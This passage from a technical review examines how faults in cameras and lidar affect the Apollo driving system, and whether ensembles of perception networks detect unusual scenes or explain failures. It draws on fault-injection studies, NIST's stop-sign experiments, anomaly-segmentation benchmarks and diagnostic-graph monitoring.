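Even the least harmful lidar fault caused violations in more scenarios than the most harmful camera fault. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the sensors' roles in Apollo, which relies mainly on lidar to locate and avoid obstacles and uses the camera to help classify them. The lidar still measures the correct distances if the camera turns slightly, but if the lidar turns, the measured positions are wrong, and the camera can't correct them because it doesn't measure distance directly.

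The contrast between a deflected lidar and one that has lost beams fits this explanation. A lidar that has lost beams produces fewer points, but they are in the right places, whereas a deflected lidar produces a dense and plausible point cloud in the wrong place. Tian and colleagues also suggest that Apollo can adapt to an ageing lidar by gradually relying more on other sensors. They injected faults into individual scenarios and did not follow a lidar as it aged, so their tests provide little evidence for this.

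The low counts for minor camera faults may mean that the lidar compensates for the camera's errors, as Tian and colleagues argue, or that Apollo hardly uses the camera to avoid obstacles. The second cannot be the full explanation, because a broken lens caused violations in about a third of the scenarios even though the lidar was intact. Tian and colleagues found that such severe faults led to missed and misclassified objects, and that violations occurred when nearby objects changed their motion.

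For some tasks, Apollo has no second sensor to fall back on. A reddish white balance made it mistake green lights for red and stop at the junction. A yellowish one made it mistake yellow lights for green and drive through. Lidar does not measure the colour of a traffic light, so it cannot correct either error.

The paper's explanations don't fit every result. Tian and colleagues write that heavy snow and ice both block much of the lens, but snow caused violations in 22.6 scenarios and ice in only 2.7. The difference may come from how they modelled the two faults.

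### Faults in both sensors

Tian and colleagues think that several sensors rarely develop independent faults at once, so they combined only faults that one condition could cause, which are possible common-mode failures. A bumpy road might misalign the camera and the lidar, sleet might cover both, and strong light might overexpose the camera and saturate the lidar's detectors.

In the clearest case, Tian and colleagues found that strong light significantly increased the frequency of violations when it disrupted both the camera and the lidar. They explain that the two sensors can compensate for each other when they lose different parts of the scene, but not when they lose the same part.

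Misaligning both the camera and the lidar caused violations in 95.9 scenarios, compared with 95.0 for the lidar alone. The misaligned camera could add little because the lidar fault already caused violations in nearly every scenario.

Rain on both sensors caused violations in 38.7 scenarios, far fewer than the 85.8 for contamination of the lidar alone. This is probably because the lidar fault also includes snow, mist and mud, which gives the search more ways to block the sensor, and not because a wet camera lens made the car safer. To isolate the effect of a second fault, a comparison would have to keep the first one the same.

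FADE covers only cameras and lidar, so it does not show whether radar would help when strong light affects both. Possenti and colleagues provide a toolkit that can inject faults into all three kinds of sensor. It can also combine faults within one sensor, such as a faulty lidar scanner in fog, where the point cloud has a gap and false points close to the car. They demonstrated these faults on single frames from a recorded drive, so the effect on a moving car remains to be tested.

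### Tests on a physical car

Tian and colleagues then tried to reproduce some of the violations with a small automated vehicle that ran Apollo and carried one camera and a 32-beam lidar. They covered parts of the lens with paper, scattered coloured confetti on it, turned or moved the lidar, and shone a powerful torch at the sensors from above the front of the car. They used cardboard boxes in place of other road users.

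For each fault, they selected one simulated violation at random from each of the ten repetitions and recreated it on the car. They repeated this selection five times. The table shows the share of violations that occurred again:

| Fault | Average | Lowest and highest of five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Covered lens | 60% | 50–70% |
| Scattered material on lens | 62% | 50–70% |
| Lidar deflection | 82% | 70–90% |
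| Lidar displacement | 80% | 70–90% |
| Strong light on both sensors | 92% | 80–100% |

Tian and colleagues summarise this as more than 60 per cent of the violations being reproducible. That figure covers only these five faults, which they chose because the faults had caused many violations in simulation and were safe to recreate. It does not mean that a car with a covered lens commits a violation on 60 per cent of its drives. They also report no matching fault-free drives on the physical car, so it is less certain there than in the simulator that the faults caused the violations. Still, the faults ranked similarly on the car and in simulation, which suggests that the greater harm from lidar faults is not merely a product of the simulator.

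### Comparing an ensemble with its own members

FADE compares Apollo with and without a fault, but it does not compare Apollo with a version that drives on one sensor, so it cannot show how many violations the combination of sensors prevented. A direct test would run each member of the ensemble alone, and then the full ensemble, under the same fault.

*Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an early test of this kind on a one-fifth-scale car. Three neural networks learned to steer the car around an oval track by imitating a control algorithm that had driven 100 laps. One used GPS and other measurements of the car's motion, another used the left camera, and the third used the right camera. Each network output a steering command instead of a list of objects, so this was an ensemble of complete driving systems.

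The networks were Bayesian, meaning that each estimated the uncertainty of its own command. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout, with ten runs of each network on the same input. For each network, they calculated

uncertainty = variance of the ten commands + average noise variance predicted by the network.

The car followed the network with the lowest uncertainty. Lee and colleagues decided against averaging the networks' commands because two networks might steer around an obstacle on opposite sides, and the average would steer straight into it.

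Without noise, each network could drive until the batteries ran out. Lee and colleagues then made the GPS position jump off the track or added grey bars to the camera images. With noise in its own sensor, each network crashed in all ten trials. The ensemble completed 51 laps without a failure, about a third of them with noise in one or two sensors. The table shows how often the car followed each network:

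| Noise in | GPS network | Left-camera network | Right-camera network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor | 73.4% | 13.9% | 12.7% |
| GPS | 22.7% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| Left camera | 72.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| Both cameras | 83.6% | 8.1% | 8.3% |

The car still followed the affected networks some of the time, partly because the noise was intermittent. The experiment shows that separate members can take over from each other, but the conditions were favourable. Noise never affected all three sensors at once, and it looked very different from the training data, which raised the networks' uncertainty. GPS noise raised it by orders of magnitude, whereas noise in the left camera only doubled it. A camera that repeated an old but clear image might not raise it at all. The track was empty and familiar. On a public road, a network that relies on GPS could not replace a camera, because GPS cannot detect a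 pedestrian.

No closed-loop study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare a perception ensemble with its own members under the same sensor faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It compares a driving model alone with the same model plus a separate safety layer, by making the model miss a parked obstacle in a simulator and testing whether the safety layer brakes in time. The layer uses a conventional geometric algorithm to find obstacles in the lidar data. Under stated conditions, it is certain to detect any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance, which determines the highest speed at which the car can still stop.

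This design tests protection against a network's errors, not against sensor faults. Bansal and colleagues assume that every sensor works correctly and that obstacles do not move. The driving model and the safety layer both use lidar, so a fault such as the deflection in FADE could cause errors in both at once.

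## Experiments on whether ensembles notice unusual scenes

Checks for sensor faults don't detect unusual scenes, so advocates of ensembles hope to detect them from disagreement among the members. Networks trained on the same examples give similar outputs for familiar objects, but their training doesn't force them to agree about unfamiliar ones, such as a sofa on a motorway. Researchers have tested this idea on small photographs, stop signs in a simulator and pictures of unfamiliar objects in the road.

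### Deep ensembles and the two parts of uncertainty

Much of this research uses deep ensembles, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell proposed as a source of uncertainty estimates in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). Engineers train one network design several times, often five, on the same data. Each copy starts from different random weights and processes the examples in a different order, so the copies make somewhat different errors. The ensemble outputs the average of their probabilities.

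A common measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a yes-or-no question it runs from 0 bits, when the answer is certain, to 1 bit, when both answers are equally likely. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits exactly into two parts:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the members + disagreement between them.

Researchers call the disagreement term mutual information. It is zero if all members output the same probabilities. Suppose that two networks estimate the probability that a patch of road contains an obstacle:

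| Case | Probabilities | Total | Members' average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and opposed | 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Both undecided | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both confident that it is background | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The opposed networks and the undecided ones have the same total uncertainty, but probably for different reasons. If two confident networks contradict each other, one of them is badly wrong, which suggests a gap in what they learned (epistemic uncertainty). If both are undecided, the image may be too dark or blurred to tell what it shows (aleatoric uncertainty). *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation* (2018) found some support for this distinction in street scenes, where mutual information was high inside the outlines of objects that confused the network.

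The last row is the dangerous case, because if the patch contains a mattress, both networks are wrong and their disagreement is still zero. They were trained to recognise a fixed list of classes and to treat everything else as background. An empty patch of road would produce the same numbers. The problem is worse for object detectors, because when every member misses an object, there are no boxes from which to calculate a spread.

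Disagreement among ensemble members often does help identify unfamiliar images in tests on small photographs. Researchers typically train networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, then add pictures of house numbers and measure how well the uncertainty separates the two. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that deep ensembles did this better than a single network or Monte Carlo dropout. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), three of four methods with five members scored between 0.917 and 0.943 on the house numbers, and the fourth scored 0.843. A method that needs only one network scored 0.885. In *Courtroom Analogy* (2026), however, a specially designed single network scored 91.6, compared with 84.8 for a five-member deep ensemble.

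In these tests the whole image is unfamiliar. On a road, the unfamiliar object may cover only a few hundred pixels of an otherwise ordinary scene, so an ensemble's success at flagging images of house numbers is weak evidence that it would notice a mattress in the road.

### Five detectors approaching a stop sign

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, by Apostol Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measures how much five detectors disagree as a car in the Carla simulator approaches a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h). The detectors, which process the car's camera images, are YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR, all trained on COCO. For each distance, the researchers calculated the mean and standard deviation of the detectors' confidence that a stop sign was present, counting any confidence below 0.20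 as zero.

They treated perception as safe if the mean reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign and then stayed at or above that level. The car needs roughly that distance to stop on a dry road, including about 13 metres covered during a one-second reaction time. A mean of 0.75 requires the five scores to add up to 3.75, so at least four detectors must report the sign with considerable confidence. A car that braked for any single report would have reacted earlier in some of the runs that count as failures.

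The first set of experiments combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four arrangements of the sign. It was in full view, behind an ambulance parked in one of two positions, or in front of a fire engine that camouflaged it. This gave 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 added more extreme weather and further obstacles, including trees, graffiti and altered signs. In a large share of the scenarios, the mean passed 0.75 in time and the spread narrowed as the car approached. Fog and low light did the most harm among the weather settings. Vassilev and colleagues describe eight failures in detail:

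| Experiment | Scene | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it settles above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | Clear day, ambulance partly hides sign | near 0 | about 13 m |
| 325 | Rainy night, ambulance | near 0 | about 12.5 m |
| 330 | Rainy day, ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| 689 | Night with cloud, rain and fog, ambulance | near 0 | 11–12 m |
| 156 | Heavy rain, fog and low sun, tree | 0.70 | about 8 m |
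| 438 | Clear day, altered sign | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| 690 | Glare, altered sign | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| 842 | Fog and low sun, altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

The researchers picked these runs to illustrate how perception can fail, so the table doesn't measure how often it does. If anything, the rainy runs look safer than they were, because the criterion used the dry-road stopping distance for every run. By the paper's formula, a car needs about 51 metres to stop on wet asphalt.

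In experiment 117, the weather was clear but an ambulance hid part of the sign. Mean confidence was still near zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only when the car was within 13.55 metres of the sign, a distance it would cover in about a second at 30 mph. With a one-second reaction time, the car would start to brake as it reached the sign. The detectors disagreed strongly, but mostly after the car had passed the point where it could stop comfortably. Braking at the first disagreement would have slowed the car as it crossed the junction but not stopped it in time.

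In experiment 438 the weather was also clear and nothing blocked the view, but the researchers had changed the sign's contrast, texture and colour. Between about 44 and 35 metres, mean confidence was around 0.65 and the spread was wide. At 31.55 metres the mean had dropped to about 0.15 and the spread had narrowed, so most of the detectors now gave the same wrong answer. By the stopping distance the mean had recovered only to about 0.40.

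A monitor that used only the spread in the current image would have rated the detectors as more reliable at 31.55 metres than at 40. One that stored the earlier disagreement could have slowed the car while there was still room to stop. This improvement is fairly easy to add, but it works only if the members disagree at some point during the approach.

The spread narrows partly because scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of μ cannot have a standard deviation above √(μ(1 − μ)). This limit is 0.48 for a mean of 0.65, 0.36 for a mean of 0.15 and 0.14 for a mean of 0.02, so the spread has to shrink towards zero as the last detectors stop detecting the sign. Vassilev and colleagues call a low mean with a low spread a critical indicator of systemic failure, but researchers can interpret it that way only because they know the sign is there. A car receives the same outputs on a road without a stop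 sign, so it would need another source, such as a map, to tell the two situations apart.

The team also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing in front of it, and describes two runs. A human driver stayed in control, and the test used only the car's camera, not its lidar or radar. At 10 mph, the five detectors' mean confidence rose above 0.75 at about 28 metres, fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres, and recovered at about 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. The spread widened sharply during the drop, so the detectors' disagreement gave a warning. At 25 mph, the mean stayed near zero until the car was within its stopping distance of 19 metres, and the spread stayed near zero too because all five detectors had missed the sign.

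Two runs are too few to show whether speed caused the difference, and Vassilev and colleagues present them only as a qualitative check. The runs show that unanimous misses also happen outside the simulator. More varied detectors might have done better, since these five were trained on the same images and came from two design families. Nagao and Machida's results for successive YOLO releases suggest that such closely related detectors share most of their errors.

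### Obstacles that belong to no known class

All five detectors had learned to recognise stop signs. Benchmarks for anomaly segmentation test a harder case, in which a method must find the pixels of objects outside its training classes. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) explain in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* that ordinary networks struggle with this because they must assign every pixel to a known class and tend to be overconfident even about objects absent from their training data.

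Two scores are standard. Average precision (AP) is calculated over pixels here and runs from 0 to 100. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal pixels that a method flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of the anomalous ones. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019) compared disagreement with other warning signals on photographs of objects left on roads (Lost & Found) and on street scenes with objects added digitally (Static):

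| Warning signal | Lost & Found: AP | Lost & Found: false alarms | Static: AP | Static: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 2.9 | 44.8% | 15.4 | 39.8% |
| Disagreement in a Bayesian network | 9.8 | 38.5% | 48.7 | 15.5% |
| Distance from familiar features | 3.5 | 30.0% | 44.0 | 20.2% |
| Extra class trained on unknown objects | 10.3 | 22.1% | 45.0 | 19.4% |

Disagreement was clearly more informative than the entropy of one network, and on the digitally altered scenes it was the best of these four signals. But it was far from usable on the real photographs. In the benchmark's validation images, anomalies cover 0.23 per cent of the picture and normal surroundings 81 per cent, according to pixel counts from Chan and colleagues. With those proportions, if a threshold caught 95 per cent of the obstacle pixels, only about 7 of every 1,000 pixels it flagged would be correct.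 The Bayesian network was also worse at its ordinary task. Its predicted regions overlapped the true ones by 73.8 per cent on average, compared with 80.3 per cent for the standard network.

SegmentMeIfYouCan has more varied scenes and keeps its labels private, so developers cannot tune their methods to the answers. Its anomaly track consists of 100 images with 26 kinds of unfamiliar object, such as animals and unusual vehicles, anywhere in the scene. The obstacle track has 327 images of objects on the road ahead, some of them at night or in snow. These objects are small, covering 0.12 per cent of the image on average. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *OoDDINO*, list results for methods built for the task, including these:

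| Method | Anomaly track: AP | Anomaly track: false alarms | Obstacle track: AP | Obstacle track: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding density | 37.5 | 70.8% | 0.8 | 46.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 85.5 | 15.0% | 85.1 | 0.8% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 88.7 | 14.6% | 93.2 | 0.2% |
| RbA | 90.9 | 11.6% | 91.8 | 0.5% |
| RbA with OoDDINO | 85.6 | 7.7% | 94.5 | 0.05% |

The best of these methods do not rely on disagreement between ensemble members. RbA gives a pixel a high anomaly score when it fits none of the known classes. Maximum-entropy training uses objects from another dataset to train the network to give uncertain predictions for anything unfamiliar. Both can detect a mattress that every member of an ordinary ensemble would confidently classify as background. OoDDINO adds a detector that draws boxes around suspicious objects, then applies different thresholds inside and outside the boxes.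 On the obstacle track, a false-alarm rate of 0.05 per cent means that about 85 per cent of flagged pixels would belong to a real obstacle.

Ordinary uncertainty is still useful in such systems. OoDDINO's box detector takes a map of the network's entropy as one input, and it found more objects when it combined this map with two others than when it used any one of the three alone.

Results from 2026 continue the trend. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a precision–recall score of 92.8 and 2.9 per cent false alarms on the anomaly track, without retraining the underlying network. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports 2.3 per cent false alarms on Fishyscapes Static, compared with 15.5 per cent for disagreement in 2019. The comparison favours the newer method, which used the validation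 images and a more modern network. Liu and colleagues describe multi-model uncertainty and Monte Carlo dropout as less accurate for this task, but their tables include no plain ensemble. Purpose-built methods have clearly improved a great deal, but how far an ensemble of current networks would trail them is much less clear.

The high scores also need careful interpretation. Liu and colleagues combined their system with another method, RPL, and reported an AP on the anomaly track of 87.3 in one comparison and 92.1 in another, so a lead of a few points means little. Pixel-based scores also favour methods that find large objects. When Liu and colleagues counted objects instead, their best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 89.9 on the obstacle track but only 56.1 on the anomaly track. *SAFe* (2026) uses two newer benchmarks that address this problem. OoDIS labels each unfamiliar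 object separately, and ISSU tests methods both on scenes like those in their training and on scenes from another dataset.

An engineer can combine the two approaches by adding an anomaly detector to an ensemble. The detector should be useful because it is trained differently from the other members. The car would then slow down for an object that the detector flags, even if no other member can classify it.

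### Whether one larger network would do as well

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) raise a more basic objection to the case for disagreement, arguing that a single larger network can provide the same benefits. They accept that an ensemble beats its individual members, but ask whether the members' disagreement contributes anything that a better single network lacks.

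Abe and colleagues tested 13 deep ensembles, each made of five image classifiers, on familiar test images and on shifted ones, such as new photographs of the same classes or pictures with artificial blur and fog. The members disagreed more on the shifted images, as advocates of ensembles expect, but the difference almost vanished among images with the same average uncertainty across members. The shifted set contained more images that each network was already uncertain about by itself, so a single network's uncertainty would have given much the same warning.

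Their explanation starts from the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth. The averaged prediction scores lower than the members do on average, by exactly the variance of their predictions. If the obstacle is real, the two opposed networks from the earlier table score 0.0002 and 1.9602, an average of 0.98. Their averaged prediction of 0.5 scores 0.50, an improvement equal to the variance of 0.48. Disagreement therefore measures how much the ensemble gains from averaging.

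Abe and colleagues then compared an ensemble of four copies of a small network with one wider network of similar accuracy. The ensemble and the wider network improved on the single small network by similar amounts on the same images. Ensembles also showed no special resistance to shifted data, where their accuracy was about what would be expected from their performance on familiar images. The findings held for ensembles of different architectures and for Monte Carlo dropout.

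The strongest reply to this objection is that a car's ensemble can be more diverse than those in the study, whose members all received the same image. A larger camera network cannot measure distance as lidar does, and it loses its input when mud covers the lens. The objection is therefore much more serious for five camera detectors, as in the NIST study, than for separate camera, lidar and radar channels.

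The shifted images also mostly showed familiar kinds of object, so Abe and colleagues did not test whether a larger classifier notices an unfamiliar object, such as a mattress, better than an ensemble does. The tests with house numbers do address unfamiliar objects, but their results are mixed. Ensembles have a slight practical advantage because engineers can use an existing design and train the copies in parallel. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports that deep ensembles are still widely regarded as the best practical method for estimating uncertainty.

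None of these replies shows that disagreement can identify an unusual scene when every member is confidently wrong. A larger network trained on the same images may well be wrong too, so the objection gives no reason to expect that replacing the ensemble with one would solve the problem.

### Computing cost and cheaper substitutes

A deep ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation as one network, both to train and to run on each image, and the car has to store all five sets of weights. Monte Carlo dropout trains and stores only one network, but it usually doesn't save running time because it runs that network several times in succession.

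Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026), in *GroupEnsemble*, found a way to get several sets of detections from one run. Their method works with DETR, a type of detector in which an encoder first extracts features from the image. A decoder then uses a few hundred learned queries to search those features, and each query can produce one detection. An existing training method gives the detector five groups of queries and discards four of them after training. GroupEnsemble keeps all five:

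1. The decoder processes the five groups at the same time, and a mask prevents them from exchanging information.
2. Each group produces a complete set of detections.
3. The system clusters and averages matching boxes, much as weighted boxes fusion does, and uses the spread within each cluster as the uncertainty of the object's position.

The final confidence is the highest confidence in the cluster multiplied by the share of groups that detected the object. If three of five groups detect a cyclist with confidences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 0.8 × 3/5 = 0.48.

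Yang and colleagues tested the method on street scenes from Cityscapes. PDQ is a score that rises with the accuracy of both the detections and their uncertainty estimates. Calibration error is the gap between confidence and precision, so lower is better.

| Method | PDQ | Calibration error | mAP | Decoder time | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single detector | 9.4 | 11.8 | 37.8 | 10.7 ms | 43.2 million |
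| Monte Carlo dropout | 18.9 | 10.9 | 38.5 | 18.4 ms | 43.2 million |
| Five separate decoders | 19.3 | 9.8 | 38.8 | 53.4 ms | 89.3 million |
| GroupEnsemble | 18.8 | 10.4 | 38.7 | 18.4 ms | 43.5 million |
| GroupEnsemble with dropout | 21.4 | 10.4 | 39.2 | 18.4 ms | 43.5 million |

GroupEnsemble nearly matched the five separate decoders in about a third of the time, and adding dropout to it gave the best PDQ. Without dropout, it was no better overall than Monte Carlo dropout, which Yang and colleagues had also rearranged to run in a single pass. The single detector's PDQ is low partly because it doesn't estimate uncertainty in the position of its boxes. Using more than five groups helped only slightly. Nine groups raised PDQ from 18.8 to 19.7 and took 26.6 milliseconds.

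The savings look larger than they would be in a car. The times exclude the encoder, which every method also needs, and were measured on a workstation graphics card. Yang and colleagues call the five decoders a deep ensemble, but the decoders share one encoder. Five complete detectors would have about 216 million parameters and would be more independent. If the shared encoder misses an object's features, all five decoders have to work without them, and the same is true of GroupEnsemble's five groups.

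In simulated fog with a visibility of 150 metres, the single detector's mAP fell to 26.1, and the best alternative recovered hardly any of the lost accuracy, reaching 26.6. The separate decoders reduced the calibration error from 17.1 to 12.1, so their confidence scores were a better guide to which detections to trust. The objects were of familiar classes, so the experiment leaves open whether a low-compute ensemble would notice an object of an unknown class.

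Conformal prediction uses a single detector instead of an ensemble. Engineers run the detector on labelled images that it did not train on, record how far each edge of its boxes is from the true edge, and choose a margin large enough to cover, say, 90 per cent of the boxes. To guarantee that all four edges of a box fall within their margins 90 per cent of the time, each edge must do so 97.5 per cent of the time. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) adjust the margin to the detector's own estimate of how difficult each object is. On three driving datasets, this improved a combined measure of width and accuracy by up to 39 per cent without reducing coverage.

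The guarantee applies only when the images on the road resemble those used to set the margins, and images of an unusual scene do not. Ries and colleagues included a test on a different dataset for this reason, but good coverage there does not extend the guarantee to every new scene. The method also cannot put a margin around an object the detector missed.

Another substitute runs one detector on several altered copies of an image, such as copies with simulated weather changes, and measures how well the detected boxes overlap. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to compare two detectors without labelled data. In one test, the score and a standard accuracy measure favoured the same detector on 94.7 per cent of images. That figure covers only images where both measures showed a clear difference, which excludes nearly two thirds of those on which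 the accuracy measure was conclusive. With a less selective threshold, agreement fell to 75.1 per cent.

Manoharan and colleagues' simplified model of the method also shows why agreement between copies doesn't reliably reveal detection failures. If a detector finds an object in each copy independently with probability p, two copies give the same result with probability p² + (1 − p)². A detector that finds the object 90 per cent of the time therefore gives the same result in 82 per cent of comparisons, and so does one that finds it only 10 per cent of the time. In practice, they assign a score of zero when neither copy produces a detection. This stops a complete miss from counting as agreement, but an empty road also scores zero.

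## Tests of what an ensemble can explain

Suppose a car brakes hard on an empty road. If the recording includes each ensemble member's output, an engineer can usually tell which member reported an obstacle. The engineer can identify the faulty component from these outputs only if enough members were right. The outputs are least useful for explaining why the car braked instead of driving on, because the planner chooses the action.

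### Which member the output relied on

With a voting rule, the votes are a complete record of how the ensemble reached its decision. Suppose the camera and the radar report a pedestrian and the lidar doesn't. Both reports were necessary under the consensus rule, since removing either would leave only one vote out of three, but either would have been enough under the affirmative rule.

A gate makes the record harder to interpret, because a large weight on an expert does not mean the output depended on it. In the following example, the gate combines three estimates of the probability that an object is present, and the system reports the object if the result exceeds 0.5. To remove an expert, the engineer drops its estimate and rescales the other weights to add up to 1.

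| Camera (weight 0.6) | Lidar (weight 0.3) | Radar (weight 0.1) | Output | Without camera | Without radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

In the first row, the camera has the largest weight, but removing it changes nothing. In the second row, the radar has the smallest weight, yet the system would not report the object without it. The engineer therefore needs the experts' outputs as well as the weights.

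Pavlitskaya, Hubschneider and colleagues (2020), in *Using Mixture of Expert Models to Gain Insights into Semantic Segmentation*, used a gate to make road-scene segmentation easier to interpret. They trained each expert on a different part of the data, such as one type of driving scenario, and trained the gate to weight the experts' outputs. On the A2D2 driving dataset, the combined model was about as accurate as a single network trained on all the data.

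The gate's weights give fairly limited information. If one expert was trained on motorways and another on city streets, a high weight for the first shows that the gate treated the scene as a motorway, but not which object in the image mattered.

A disagreement map is more specific because it marks every pixel that the experts classify differently. If the city expert labels a patch as a person and the motorway expert labels it as road, an engineer can see the conflict at once. The map doesn't show which expert is right, and it is blank wherever both make the same mistake. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses this type of network to produce numerical uncertainty estimates that can serve as warnings.

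A map of which expert processed each part of a scene can look informative without establishing what each expert responds to. In *Point-MoE* (2025), a network for three-dimensional point clouds, experts specialised in vehicle bodies, building facades and road surfaces, although they weren't explicitly trained to. The paper relates this specialisation to the position and distance of the points, so an expert that often receives vehicle bodies may be responding to points at a certain height and distance rather than to vehicles as such.

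Researchers can find out whether such a pattern matters by changing the weights and measuring the effect. *LG-FiLM* (2026) reports this kind of test for a network with eight experts that turns raw camera data into finished photographs:

| Change to the weights | Loss of image quality |
|---|---|
| Average each expert's weight over the whole image | 0.026 dB |
| Shuffle the weights between positions in the image | 0.030 dB |
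| Give each expert another expert's weight | 4.42 dB |

Decibels are logarithmic, so a loss of 4.42 decibels multiplies the mean squared error by about 2.8, whereas a loss of 0.030 decibels raises it by only 0.7 per cent. Which expert received which weight therefore mattered a great deal, but where in the image the weights applied hardly mattered. A map of the weights would have been a poor explanation of this network's output, however sensible it looked. There seems to be no comparable test of a gate for road scenes, so it is unclear how far the result applies to them.

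In driving experiments, the choice of expert does not always change when an input is degraded. Lee and colleagues' small test car relied much less on its GPS network when the GPS data was noisy, but Park and colleagues' gate hardly reacted to fog. An engineer looking only at that gate's choices would have seen little sign that fog had degraded the sensors.

### Which component failed

If the camera and the lidar disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but one comparison is not enough to tell which. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) combines many comparisons in a diagnostic graph, which links each comparison to the faults it can reveal. The method needs only the components' outputs, so it works for both neural networks and conventional algorithms.

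Take a camera, a lidar and a radar that all cover a stretch of road with one pedestrian on it. In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

1. Engineers list the possible faults. Here, each of the three detectors may miss an object or report one that isn't there.
2. They define a test for each pair of detectors. The test fails if the two detectors report different numbers of objects.
3. The monitor runs the tests and records the pattern of passes and failures.
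4. It searches for the smallest set of faults that would explain the failed tests.

The table shows what happens as more detectors miss the pedestrian:

| Detectors that miss the pedestrian | Camera–lidar | Camera–radar | Lidar–radar | Fault identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | fail | fail | pass | Camera |
| Camera and lidar | pass | fail | fail | Radar |
| All three | pass | pass | pass | None |

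In the first row, a camera fault explains both failures, and any other explanation needs at least two faults. In the second row, the method identifies the radar as faulty, although it was the only detector that was right. In the third row, the method finds no fault.

Antonante and colleagues prove how many simultaneous faults a graph can always identify correctly. If each test compares two components and may pass when both are wrong, the graph needs at least 2κ + 1 possible faults, and enough tests between them, to identify κ faults. The graph in the example has three possible faults, so it can guarantee a correct result only for a single fault. Majority voting has the same limit, so a common-mode failure that affects two of three detectors causes both the diagnosis and the vote to fail.

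They then built a graph for Apollo, the driving system that Tian and colleagues later tested with injected faults. It covers the lidar, camera and radar detectors and the module that fuses their results. Each of the four outputs can have three faults: a missing or false object, a position error of more than 2.5 metres, or a wrong class. There are six pairs of outputs and three tests for each pair, 18 in all. How many faults this graph can certainly identify depends on what a passed test means:

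| Assumption about the tests | Simultaneous faults the graph can always identify |
|---|---|
| A test fails whenever anything it checks is faulty | 5 |
| A test may pass if everything it checks is faulty | 3 |
| A test may pass if anything it checks is faulty | 0 |

Antonante and colleagues describe the last kind of test as the easiest to build. They assumed this kind of test when they searched for the smallest set of faults in Apollo, so the guarantee didn't apply to that experiment.

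Their test for missing objects can pass even when a sensor has missed one. Suppose the lidar reports a pedestrian, while the camera misses the pedestrian and reports a false object 10 metres away. Each list contains one object, so the test passes. The position test would then pair the two objects and fail. An engineer would learn that the sensors disagree, but would look for a position error instead of a missed pedestrian.

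#### Using probabilities

A second version of the method allows for unreliable tests. For each fault i, it uses a probability dᵢ that the test detects the fault and a probability aᵢ that it raises a false alarm. The probability that a test passes is

P(pass) = product of (1 − dᵢ) over the faults present × product of (1 − aᵢ) over the faults absent.

The monitor learns these values from examples and searches for the most probable combination of faults. If d is 0.9 and a is 0.05 for both detectors in a comparison, the test passes about 90 per cent of the time when both are right, 9.5 per cent when one is wrong, and 1 per cent when both are wrong.

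The last figure describes a common-mode failure poorly. Two detectors that miss the same pedestrian produce matching lists, so the comparison passes, but the formula assumes that a second fault makes the test more likely to fail. Training can adjust the probabilities but cannot make the formula represent two faults that hide each other.

#### Results in Apollo

Antonante and colleagues ran Apollo in a simulator in ten kinds of difficult scene, including an overturned lorry, a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck and two turkeys on the road. They varied the time of day and the weather. The monitor had to identify which of 16 possible faults were present. Twelve of the faults concerned the outputs, and four concerned the modules that produced them.

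| Method | All faults | Output faults | Module faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable combination of faults | 93.30% | 96.72% | 83.03% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.06% | 93.69% | 83.18% |
| Assume the less reliable component is faulty | 92.39% | 94.65% | 85.61% |
| Assume every component in a failed test is faulty | 84.85% | 89.09% | 72.12% |

The 96.72 per cent that the paper's text gives as the overall accuracy covers only the outputs, as its own table shows. Overall, the probabilistic version beat the simple reliability rule by less than one percentage point, or 24 more correct decisions out of 2,640 on 165 test samples. The rule, which ranks the radar as most reliable and the camera as least, was better at identifying the faulty module.

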